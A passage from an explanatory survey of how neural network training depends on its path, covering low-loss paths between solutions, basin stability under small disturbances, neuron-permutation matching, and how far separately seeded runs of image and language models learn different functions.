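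Tian and colleagues' method gradually turns one network into another, changing one layer, or group of layers, at a time, roughly in order from input to output. It moves the layer slightly towards the other network's, rescales its weights so that their spread doesn't shrink, and trains for a few steps to bring the loss back down. It repeats these steps until the layer reaches the other network's. The method worked consistently across at least ten repetitions for each of three architectures on CIFAR-10. With extra tuning, it found a path between two ResNet18s on which the training loss stayed below 0.006.

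All solutions found by SGD may belong to a single connected low-loss region, but no existing theory proves this for modern networks. Even if they do, the networks along a path through that region need not be equally good. On the ResNet18 paths, the test loss rose while the training loss stayed low, so the networks' predictions on new images must have changed.

### Why SGD doesn't travel along these paths

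SGD seldom follows the low-loss paths that connect one solution to another, even though its noise might be expected to carry the network along them. Di Carlo and colleagues examined the curvature along these paths to find out why.

In one experiment, Wide ResNets were trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs each from different random seeds, and pairs of solutions were joined using AutoNEB. The loss on these paths was often lower than at the endpoints, so no loss barrier separated the solutions. But the curvature, measured by either the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian, rose sharply towards the middle. Beyond the first stretch of the path, the loss stayed almost constant while the curvature kept rising, so a falling loss can't account for the increase.

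In the two-neuron network, by contrast, the total curvature equals 2 along the whole quarter circle, so no entropic force would oppose movement along it. Whether two connected solutions are separate in practice therefore depends on how the curvature varies between them.

Di Carlo and colleagues measured the force directly by starting networks at points inside a path and training them with a modified SGD, which took 15 ordinary steps and then moved the weights back to the nearest point on the path. Without any correction, the networks left the path in other directions. Correcting after every step would have removed the effect, because the force comes from noise acting over several steps.

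The networks drifted back to the nearest endpoint of the path, and those that started farther from it took longer. Near the end of the path their loss rose, because the pull towards lower curvature was stronger than the loss gradient. The drift was faster with smaller batches and with larger learning rates. The learning rate still mattered when time was measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which accounts for the longer steps. The return time grew roughly exponentially with batch size. Adam and SGD with momentum responded more strongly to the changes in curvature than plain SGD.

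All this is expected from the entropic force derived earlier, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. Di Carlo and colleagues call the rise in curvature an entropic barrier. It makes a crossing extremely unlikely but not impossible. They found a similar rise on straight low-loss lines between networks that had shared the first part of their training.

Di Carlo and colleagues' main caveat is that a great many low-loss paths join any two solutions, and their search method favours some of them. They are somewhat reassured that curved and straight paths gave similar results, even though the two methods have different biases. The trouble Tian and colleagues had with AutoNEB is less of a concern here because Di Carlo and colleagues checked the loss on their own paths. But other paths may still avoid the high curvature.

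Part of the rise in curvature between the endpoints could also come from unequal training, since SGD had 200 epochs to find flat regions at the endpoints, while the path search ran for only 25. The experiment shows the direction of the force along the path, but not where an unconstrained network would end up, because networks leave the path when nothing holds them there. One could test this by releasing networks from the middle of a path and checking whether they later have a low barrier to either endpoint.

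### The comparison with glass

Physicists who study glass have a well-developed method for testing whether a slow system is stuck behind barriers. The method also applies to a neural network if we again treat the weights as particle positions and the loss as the energy.

Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, measured how far the weights move between step t_w and step t_w + t:

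Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = average over all weights of [w(t_w) − w(t_w + t)]².

In a system that has settled down, the distance moved between two times depends only on the difference t between them. In a glass, it also depends on t_w, the glass's age at the first of those times. An older glass takes longer to move a given distance, which physicists call ageing.

"Comparing Dynamics: Deep Neural Networks versus Glassy Systems" describes three stages in the training of four kinds of network, from one with a single wide hidden layer to a ResNet18. At first the loss hardly changed. Then it fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the network aged as a glass does, with its weights changing more slowly the longer it had trained. Once the loss was close to zero, this ageing stopped and the weights kept drifting along the bottom of the loss landscape.

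The comparison with glass fails at the end of training, because the overparameterised networks reached the bottom of the loss, whereas a standard model of glass gets stuck at a high energy and would take exponentially long to reach its minimum. Baity-Jesi and colleagues conclude that training slows down because more and more directions become flat, not because the network has to cross high barriers. This conflicts with Hoffer and colleagues' explanation for the logarithmic growth in distance, but not with the growth itself.

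Networks with too few weights for their data did behave like a typical glass. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023) also associates glass-like ageing with underparameterised networks. In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with artificial noise at a controlled temperature. They saw ageing at low temperatures, but they did not see relaxation times become infinite at any temperature above zero, or the caging that traps particles in a glass. This is weak evidence against the idea that grokking is the slow relaxation of a glass, though networks don't usually grok on ordinary image tasks like these.

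Free movement at the bottom of the loss landscape is compatible with entropic confinement if the weights move widely within a low-curvature region but rarely cross the higher-curvature regions around it. The glass measurements show how far the weights move, but not whether they could reach another run's solution.

### Does staying local make the solution path-dependent?

If SGD stays close to its starting weights, that can be enough to make its final weights depend mostly on where it started. Two runs that start a distance D apart and each move no further than r end at least D − 2r apart. In the lazy model with 10,000 neurons, two random starts are typically about 200 apart and each run moves about 0.7, so the solutions are still almost 200 apart, and which one a run reaches depends almost entirely on its start.

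All these solutions compute f(x) = x, so the model's predictions don't depend on the path, even though training stays close to where it starts. With more complicated inputs, a wide lazy network can keep traces of the random function it computed before training, as linear regression does. If that starting function is zero everywhere, the differences between seeds disappear as the width grows. This is because the effect of training on a new input depends on averages over all the neurons, and in a very wide network these averages are nearly the same for every seed.

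Moving far from the initial weights doesn't guarantee that the solution is independent of them. In the diagonal network, giving one weight a larger initial value changed the prediction even though training made the weights much larger. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the networks that recovered from training on random labels had also moved much further from the weights learned on those labels. Large steps and weight decay probably caused both the movement and the recovery.

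Entropic confinement is another reason a run might stay in the region it has reached, so an early difference in weights could last. Confinement affects the network's predictions only if the regions contain different functions. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that high curvature might also separate solutions that generalise from those that overfit, but they haven't tested this. Locality alone therefore implies path dependence in the weights when runs start far enough apart, but determining whether their predictions also differ requires comparing the functions they learn.

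## When in training the final basin is fixed

If SGD rarely leaves a basin once it has settled there, knowing when it settles shows which part of training determined the solution. To find out, researchers train a network for a while, copy it and train the copies separately. If the copies end in different basins, the final basin was not yet fixed when the network was copied.

### Splitting a run in two

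Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, call this method instability analysis:

1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own random data order and augmentation.
4. Measure the error at 30 points on the straight line between the finished networks, and subtract the average error of the two endpoints from the highest value.

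The barrier is measured in error rate rather than loss. Frankle and colleagues count a network as stable if its barrier, averaged over nine comparisons, is below two percentage points.

With k = 0, the copies have identical starting weights and differ only in their data order and augmentation. That was enough to put most networks in different basins, and halfway along the line they did no better than random guessing. Only LeNet, trained on MNIST, was stable from the start. The barrier shrank as k increased, and the other networks became stable at these points:

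| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures use test error. When measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any tested k, so it is safer to call stability "early" for the small networks than for the large ones.

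Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the split, with the learning rate schedule reset. The barriers were indistinguishable from those measured without this change, so stability comes from the state the network has reached rather than the shorter training time left.

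Stability also affects how well heavily pruned networks train. Frankle and colleagues trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the others to their values at step k and trained again. The sparse networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable to SGD noise. With k = 0, a ResNet-20 that kept 17% of its weights lost 3.2 points of accuracy. With a lower learning rate or a long warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually, an even sparser ResNet-20 lost almost no accuracy.

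### Changing a single weight

In instability analysis, every minibatch after the split differs between the two copies, so the method can't show how small a difference is enough to send them to different basins. Kwok and colleagues remove all of this noise. They train both copies on the same minibatches with the same augmentation, on hardware set to compute deterministically, so the copies end up identical unless something disturbs them. They then disturb one copy once, at a chosen step, and train both to the end. The disturbance is either a rescaled gradient from one extra minibatch or random Gaussian noise, and they measure its size relative to the network's starting weights.

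For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing the initial weights by 0.01% of their size produced a large barrier in training loss. So did changing a single weight out of about a million by roughly one ten-thousandth of its typical starting size. The single-weight change is well below the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces, so fixing the random seed is probably not enough to reproduce a basin unless the arithmetic is reproducible too.

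The same disturbances had far less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training. By then the network had taken about 125 of its 25,000 steps and seen some 16,000 images, less than a third of the training set, and the learning rate was still rising towards its peak. After half of training, only disturbances of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. Some of this late stability may come from the falling learning rate and the shorter time left, since the copies did not restart the schedule. But these factors can't explain the drop in sensitivity over the first 0.5%, when almost all of training was still to come.

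Commitment to a basin is therefore a matter of degree. A stronger disturbance may still move a network to another basin after ordinary minibatch noise no longer can. The direction of the disturbance also matters, but mainly later in training. At initialisation, both kinds of disturbance produced high barriers.

### Why a tiny change can be enough

The two-weight model f(x) = abx, with target 1, has the same kind of sensitivity. Under gradient flow, the sum s = a + b follows

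ds/dt = (1 − ab)s,

so it never changes sign. From a small start, a run with a positive sum ends near (1, 1) and a run with a negative sum ends near (−1, −1), on the other side of a loss barrier.

A run starts at (0.001, −0.0009), where the weights sum to 0.0001, and ends near (1, 1). Lowering b by 0.0002 before training makes the sum −0.0001, and the run ends near (−1, −1) instead. While both weights are small, the sum grows like eᵗ. By t = 7 it is about 0.11, and b would have to fall by more than that to switch basins. At the end of training, b would have to fall by more than 2, which is 20,000 times the change needed at the start.

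This happens in the two-weight model because the run starts beside a saddle point, where the gap between two nearby runs grows exponentially. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in ResNet-20 and found it in neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier. The curves for disturbances of different sizes were also nearly indistinguishable, whereas under steady exponential growth a disturbance 100 times larger would produce a gap 100 times larger until the growth levelled off. The researchers leave the mechanism open, so the two-weight model is at best a partial explanation.

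In that model, the line a + b = 0 separates the two outcomes, so anyone who knows the starting weights can predict the result. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) describes a minimal network, trained on eight random points, whose outcome is much harder to predict. The starts that lead to one outcome can form a "riddled" set, meaning that each has other starts arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome. No finite precision in the starting weights would then guarantee a correct prediction. In one of the network's outcomes, the weights move chaotically and never settle, so it is unclear how much the result applies to training runs that converge.

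### What makes training more stable

Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with other settings. The most stable was a shallower, wider ResNet-8 with a similar number of weights. They suggest that its training is closer to the lazy regime, which would explain the stability, because a linear model with a convex loss has no barriers. Warming up over 20% of training instead of 2% also improved stability. Combining the two changes helped more than either alone, but barriers still appeared when the disturbance came at initialisation. Training with Adam was less stable than training with SGD.

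Their results for batch size and weight decay are unclear. The main text reports that larger batches make training more stable and weight decay makes it less stable, while the appendix reports the opposite for both.

### Different basins or reordered neurons?

Two runs can learn the same thing and still have a barrier between them, since swapping the neurons of the earlier two-neuron network produced one. Entezari et al. (2022), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjecture that most barriers between SGD solutions come from differences in neuron order and disappear when the neurons are suitably reordered. If so, the basins SGD reaches differ mainly in which neuron has which role.

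Testing the conjecture requires finding the reordering. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives three methods. The first pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training data. The second doesn't use the data, and looks for an order of network B's neurons that brings its weights as close as possible to network A's. The third starts from the second method's result and improves it by gradient descent on the loss halfway between the two networks' weights. The third method works best but takes far more computation.

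Matching by weights is easy with one hidden layer, because it is a standard assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs. With more layers, the best order for one layer's units depends on the order in neighbouring layers, and Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore goes through the layers in a random sequence and finds the best order for each while holding the others fixed, repeating until nothing improves. It usually finishes within seconds or minutes but may miss the best combination.

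Matching removed the barrier between independently trained networks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it removed the barrier between ResNet-20s only when they were much wider than usual, and on ImageNet it reduced the barrier by 67%. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *BUMP* that the barriers between ResNet-20s of standard or double width stay large after matching. These failures can't refute the conjecture, because a ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ possible reorderings and a better one may exist.

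Even where matching works, SGD solutions may not all share one basin. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence concerns pairs. Network B may need one reordering to connect with A and a different one to connect with C. A single basin would require one reordering of each network that connects all of them at once. The barriers among three networks did shrink with width, so this may be possible in wide networks.

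Ainsworth and colleagues also construct two perfect fits that no reordering of units can connect. SGD doesn't seem to find such solutions, so whether matching succeeds depends on how the networks were trained as well as on their architecture.

Kwok and colleagues applied weight and activation matching to their disturbed copies, and neither reduced the barriers. They concede that a better matching might exist but think it unlikely. Weight matching usually removes at least part of the barrier between networks with different starting weights, even when other methods do better, but it removed none between these copies, which began with almost identical weights. Copies with higher barriers also had less similar representations in their last block. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the instability leads to real differences in function.

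That is plausible, but the matching result alone is weak evidence for it. Their ResNet-20 had about a million weights, compared with 274,000 in Frankle and colleagues' version, so it was probably about twice as wide. At that width, matching leaves large barriers between independent runs too.

Changes to the weights other than reordering neurons can also preserve the function. In the two-weight model, reordering can't connect (1, 1) and (−1, −1) because there is only one hidden neuron. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that this obstacle disappears in a family of linear networks with at least two neurons per hidden layer. In these networks, some reordering always brings two perfect fits into the same connected piece of the zero-loss surface, though the path between them may still have to curve. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that narrow networks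 have other symmetries that matter, such as shifting features from one layer to another.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually starts from a network that is long past its unstable phase, so one would expect different fine-tuning runs to stay in one basin. This is largely true for image networks. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and disturbed one copy almost immediately. Disturbances of up to 1% of the initial scale produced no measurable barrier, whereas the same network trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights had large barriers.

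The weights of the fine-tuned copies still diverged, ending 39.4 units apart after a disturbance of 0.001% and 40.4 units apart after one a thousand times larger. The disturbance therefore changed the final weights but not the basin, and its size hardly affected the distance between the copies. Fine-tuning in the opposite direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, was slightly less stable.

More pretraining can make language models less stable when they are fine-tuned. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT language models, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two tasks, one testing whether a text answers a question and the other whether one text follows from another, the longest pretraining led to the largest barriers. OLMo-1B, a text-generating model with about a billion weights, also became less stable with more pretraining when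 fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. So did one image transformer that had received an extra round of training before fine-tuning, although its exact training schedule is unknown.

They speculate that long pretraining overfits the model to its pretraining data and makes it brittle. They cite the lower scores of MultiBERT's last checkpoint on the two tasks before fine-tuning. But all those scores were between 44% and 54% on tasks with two possible answers, close to guessing. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint was the most accurate, with 91% on the question task compared with 84% for the earliest. The loss of stability may be real, but these scores don't explain it. The fine-tuning results also average only two runs per setting.

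In the image networks that Kwok and colleagues trained from scratch, copies that ended farther apart had higher barriers between them, but in fine-tuned BERT models distance and barrier height were almost unrelated.

### The space between many branches

A connection between two copies means only that the loss is low along the line between them. In *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2022) split a run into many branches and examined the convex hull of the branches' end points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. They drew random averages and compared the training loss of each with that of the nearest end point. As a control, they moved the same distance from that end point in a random direction.

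When the branches split after an early phase of training, almost every point sampled inside the hull of their end points had lower loss than the nearest end point, while the random moves almost always raised the loss. This held for three image classifiers and for a network that reconstructs a sound wave. For a small LeNet with about 300 branches, the hull extended in roughly as many dimensions as that number of points allows. The distances between the branches were comparable to the distance each had travelled, so they were not merely close together.

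A bowl-shaped loss would explain why averaging the branches' weights does better than using a single branch. Suppose each branch ends at a random displacement z from the bottom along a direction with curvature h, so its excess loss is hz²/2. If these displacements are independent and average zero, averaging the weights of P branches divides the expected excess loss by P.

Yunis and colleagues could not find a particular moment when a run enters such a bowl. The most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian stayed small relative to the largest throughout training. The loss between two alternative next steps was also nearly always convex, usually well before the branches began to share a hull. They conclude that runs settle into a basin gradually, though they say they may have sampled these measures too sparsely to see a change.

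Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, proposes that the early phase may fix the main directions of each layer, while later training changes the rest. These directions are the singular vectors of the layer's weight matrix with the largest singular values, and they have the most influence on its output. Branches that ended without a barrier shared a small number of these top directions. Branches with no common early training shared none, even when they saw the same data in the same order after the usual splitting point. So far this is only a correlation. An experimenter could test it by changing only the top directions after the split and checking whether a barrier appears.

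### When the copies see different data

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained copies of a network from the same starting weights on different halves of the training set. The copies saw the labels in the same order, so only the examples of each class differed. With minibatches of 32 images, copies of deep networks ended in different basins, but copies of networks with one hidden layer ended in the same basin.

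Larger batches or smaller learning rates brought the deep networks back into one basin. Hepburn and colleagues explain this with an earlier formula for the strength of SGD noise,

g = η(N/B − 1),

where N is the number of training examples and B the batch size. For half of MNIST, N is 30,000, and raising B from 32 to 512 makes g about 16 times smaller. The two copies then receive more similar gradients and follow more similar routes. This explanation can't settle the contradictory batch-size results from Kwok and colleagues, whose copies saw identical minibatches and so had no such difference to reduce.

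When one copy of a ResNet was trained mostly on the first five classes and the other mostly on the last five, the two ended in different basins, even at settings where copies trained on balanced halves of the data had ended in the same one. Whether the final basin is already fixed therefore depends on how much the copies' later training differs, as well as on how long the network has trained.

Hepburn and colleagues also found that the loss barrier can be misleading. Fully connected networks with three hidden layers had no barrier in test loss, yet accuracy between them fell by about 16 points. They blame overfitting, which had already raised the test loss at the end points and so hid the rise between them. Comparing networks on the training data, as Kwok and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

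### The path chooses the basin

These experiments support part of the history view. In most networks trained from scratch, the early path determines the basin, and changing the data order alone can lead to a different one. Later training still moves the weights within that basin. Di Carlo and colleagues found that curvature can separate two copies there even after the loss barrier between them has disappeared. A small change to one weight can redirect a run, but none of these experimenters chose in advance which basin the disturbed network would reach, so this sensitivity doesn't by itself let developers control where training ends up.

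The choice of basin affects a network's behaviour only if networks in different basins behave differently, and in the two-weight model they behave the same.

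## Whether different runs learn different functions

Two runs can end in different basins and still produce the same predictions. The predictions of separately trained networks agree closely on their training data, somewhat less on new data of the same kind, and sometimes hardly at all on data unlike what they were trained on.

### Many networks, one route

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, optimiser, batch size, weight decay, augmentation and starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, for a total of 151,407 snapshots.

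Networks with different architectures have no matching weights, so they compared predictions instead. For each image, a network outputs ten probabilities, one per class. The distance between two snapshots with probabilities p and q is

d(p, q) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c)),

where n runs over the N images and c over the classes. This is the Bhattacharyya distance per image, and it is zero when the predictions are identical. With two classes, the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) are 0.07 apart, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are 0.51 apart.

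With 50,000 training images, each snapshot is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Mao and colleagues looked for a few coordinates that preserve the distances between all the snapshots. They measured success by "explained stress", which is 100% when the coordinates reproduce every distance. Three coordinates gave an explained stress of 76%, and 50 gave 98%.

Architecture affected the route most, followed by the choice of optimiser, and weight decay had little effect. Convolutional networks followed similar routes, while fully connected networks and transformers followed different ones. A large ResNet took the same route as a small one but moved along it faster. Networks that differed only in their starting weights were typically about 0.05 from their average at the same stage of training. For comparison, uniform guessing is 1.15 from the correct labels.

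Batch size and learning rate also had little effect, but this is weak evidence against the noise view. For each optimiser, Mao and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which keeps the strength of the gradient noise roughly constant.

### Why the route is so narrow

Some of the similarity arises because ordinary starting weights give nearly uniform predictions and every network that fits the data ends with predictions near the correct labels. Mao and colleagues reproduced much of the structure using coordinates built from only four points: uniform guessing, the correct labels, and two averages of networks from early and late in training. They suggest that networks of all kinds learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last.

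Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) attribute the narrow route that networks follow in training to the task itself in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*. Deep networks can fit random labels, so a lack of flexibility can't explain the narrow route. The paper analyses linear regression because linear models trained on the same images follow similar routes to deep networks.

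Let r be the list of errors on the n training examples. A step of gradient descent changes it to

r(t+1) = (I − ηK) r(t),

where I is the identity matrix and K = XXᵀ/n contains the dot products between pairs of training inputs, divided by n. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. In the image, text and sound datasets that they examined, the eigenvalues fall off very quickly, roughly by a constant factor from one to the next. They call such data "sloppy".

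Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 0.37, 0.14, ..., each smaller than the last by a factor of e, and the learning rate η is 0.5. After 20 steps, training has removed 98% of the error in the second direction, 75% in the third and only about 0.1% in the tenth. The initial errors in the weak directions are also small, so runs hardly differ there. Nearly all the visible movement is in a few strong directions that every run shares.

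The number of dimensions depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall, how long training lasts, and how large the true weights are relative to the random starting weights. Large starting weights spread the runs out and raise the dimension. The 2025 paper cites the earlier deep-network experiments as support for this, but the effect in those experiments was small. On artificial data, ten coordinates captured 87% of the stress when networks started from near-uniform predictions, and 85% when they started from ten widely separated points.

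### What training-set predictions can't reveal

Mao and colleagues also trained some convolutional networks on random labels and then on the correct ones, using plain SGD without augmentation or weight decay. Within about three epochs of the switch, most of them made nearly the same training-set predictions as networks that had started normally. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that pretraining on random labels lowered plain SGD's test accuracy by 29 points.

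Predictions on the test images resolve the conflict. There, the pretrained networks came close to the usual path midway through training, then moved away from it and ended with higher error. Their weights still carried some effect of the random labels, although it hardly showed in their predictions on the training images.

By the end of training, it could not have shown there. The sum over classes in the distance formula is at least as large as its term for the correct class, √(pₙ(correct) qₙ(correct)). It follows that

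d(p, q) ≤ (loss of p + loss of q)/2,

where the losses are cross-entropy losses on the training set. Two networks that each have a training loss of 0.01 are at most 0.01 apart on that set, however much they differ elsewhere. The formula doesn't force networks to agree halfway through training, so the shared route is a real discovery. But it concerns the order in which networks learn their training images, and it can't tell us whether they have learned the same function.

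The linear analysis has the same limit, because it doesn't cover the part of the starting weights that training leaves unchanged.

Ordinary networks still made fairly similar predictions on the CIFAR-10 test images. Three coordinates captured 63% of the stress, and networks with the same architecture tended to make the same kinds of mistakes.

### Equally accurate but not identical

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how training results vary when only the random seed changes. In the main experiment, Jordan trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and some pairs of runs differed by more than one percentage point.

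Almost all of the higher-scoring networks scored higher by chance. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other.

This happens because errors on different images are nearly independent. Let εᵢ be the fraction of runs that misclassify image i. If the errors are independent, the variance of the accuracy on n images is

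(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

which gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Only the excess over this value reflects real differences in quality, and √(0.149² − 0.145²) is about 0.03. If someone could test the networks on unlimited images of the same kind, nearly all of them would score within a tenth of a point of one another.

Equal accuracy does not mean equal predictions. Jordan relies on an earlier finding that groups of networks are well calibrated: if 30% of runs label certain images as cats, about 30% of those images really are cats. Suppose there are two classes and a fraction q of runs choose "cat" for an image, which is a cat with probability q. A random run is wrong with probability

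q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

and two random runs disagree with exactly the same probability. Two runs therefore disagree about as often as either of them is wrong. Earlier experiments found roughly the same relation with more classes, which suggests that two of Jordan's networks disagree on some 5% or 6% of test images.

The seed therefore has little effect on how well the network performs, but it modestly affects which function the network learns. Jordan also confirmed an earlier result that changing a single bit of the starting weights can cause as much disagreement between runs as changing every source of randomness, although this depends on how long training lasts. Tiny changes can thus affect a network's predictions as well as which basin it reaches.

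Different runs usually perform about equally well, but fine-tuning can be an exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. After correcting for variation due to the choice of test examples, the standard deviation in accuracy across runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Differences between seeds also grow when the test data are unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet photographs. The corrected standard deviation was 0.034 points on the usual test set but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of objects. Jordan says the reason is unknown.

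Linear regression suggests why different runs might agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ is zero in every training example. Gradient descent then leaves w₂ at its random starting value, which differs between runs. For a fairly familiar input such as (1, 0.01), w₂ changes the prediction by only 0.01w₂. For an unfamiliar one such as (1, 1), it changes the prediction by w₂, a hundred times as much. In networks too, predictions on familiar inputs may depend little on whatever training left undetermined.

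In the best-known example, from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs all began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the classifier on top. On new MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

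McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, which gives the wrong answer for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

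The range is probably so wide because these test pairs all have the same structure, so a model that relies slightly more on word overlap can change many of its answers together. Even the best run scored only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The runs seem to differ in how strongly they use this shortcut, and none had mastered the syntax.

D'Amour and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They found this problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records, often by changing only the random seed. The earlier model that fits w₁ + w₂ = 1 is a small example.

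### Basins with different strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, connected this variation to the loss landscape. They took McCoy and colleagues' MNLI models and measured the largest loss barrier on any segment of the straight line between each pair's weights. They sorted the models into two clusters using only the loss on ordinary MNLI sentences.

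The models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. A model's cluster predicted its accuracy on the word-overlap part of HANS much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Juneja and colleagues also found that models trained to recognise paraphrased questions formed clusters that matched their behaviour.

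Here, a difference in weights does give some information about predictions. But models near the boundary between the clusters showed intermediate behaviour, and the clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs.

The difference persisted with longer training. On the paraphrase task, some models that relied on the shortcut and lay near the boundary moved towards the better cluster, but those near the centre of their cluster settled more firmly into it. A check early in fine-tuning could therefore predict which strategy many runs will end up with.

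### Repeated runs of language models

The BERT experiments repeated only the fine-tuning. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues repeated the pretraining of the Pythia language models, bringing the total to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seeds changed both the starting weights and how documents were grouped into batches. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than its number of weights, so the models did not fit their training data perfectly.

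Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were at the largest model size and had sudden spikes in training loss.

The individual answers varied much more. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On the tests the paper highlights, κ between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the models were just beginning to do better than chance. It fell to about 0.5 by roughly step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

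Some of this disagreement is to be expected in small models that are often wrong, since Jordan's relation links disagreement to error. But average scores can hide skills that only some runs have. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the same Pythia runs on individual prompts. One prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model has to continue with 9.

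All ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. The point in training at which a run succeeded varied widely between seeds, though larger models succeeded earlier on average. When a run succeeded, the probability of the right answer jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier tokens. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. They attribute the differences between runs to initialisation, but the batches differed too, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

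In the larger models, the seed affected when the skill appeared but not whether it appeared. In the smaller models, the seed changed the final result, at least for this length of training.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar pattern with many more seeds. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into those that succeeded and those that failed. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with model size, although results from only one run at each size could show a sudden leap.

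They also gave the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B a new random final attention layer and output layer 80 times. They then trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions:

| Share of questions in the training text | Result across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near zero |
| 10% | One group near zero, another at or above 25% |
| Over 20% | All around or above 25% |

Random guessing among the options would score 25%. The runs near zero had failed to produce answers in the required format, so the split is more about format than knowledge. The loss also split into two groups, so the split isn't an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong. With 10% questions, a model three times as large reached about 25% or more in every run.

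Seeds seem to matter most when a model has barely enough capacity or data to learn a skill. A larger model may learn that skill in every run but a harder one only in some. If so, larger models would still depend on the path, but for different skills. Checking this at the largest scales would be very expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a model with 7 billion weights, but the checkpoints had not been released.

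### The same answers with different internal structure

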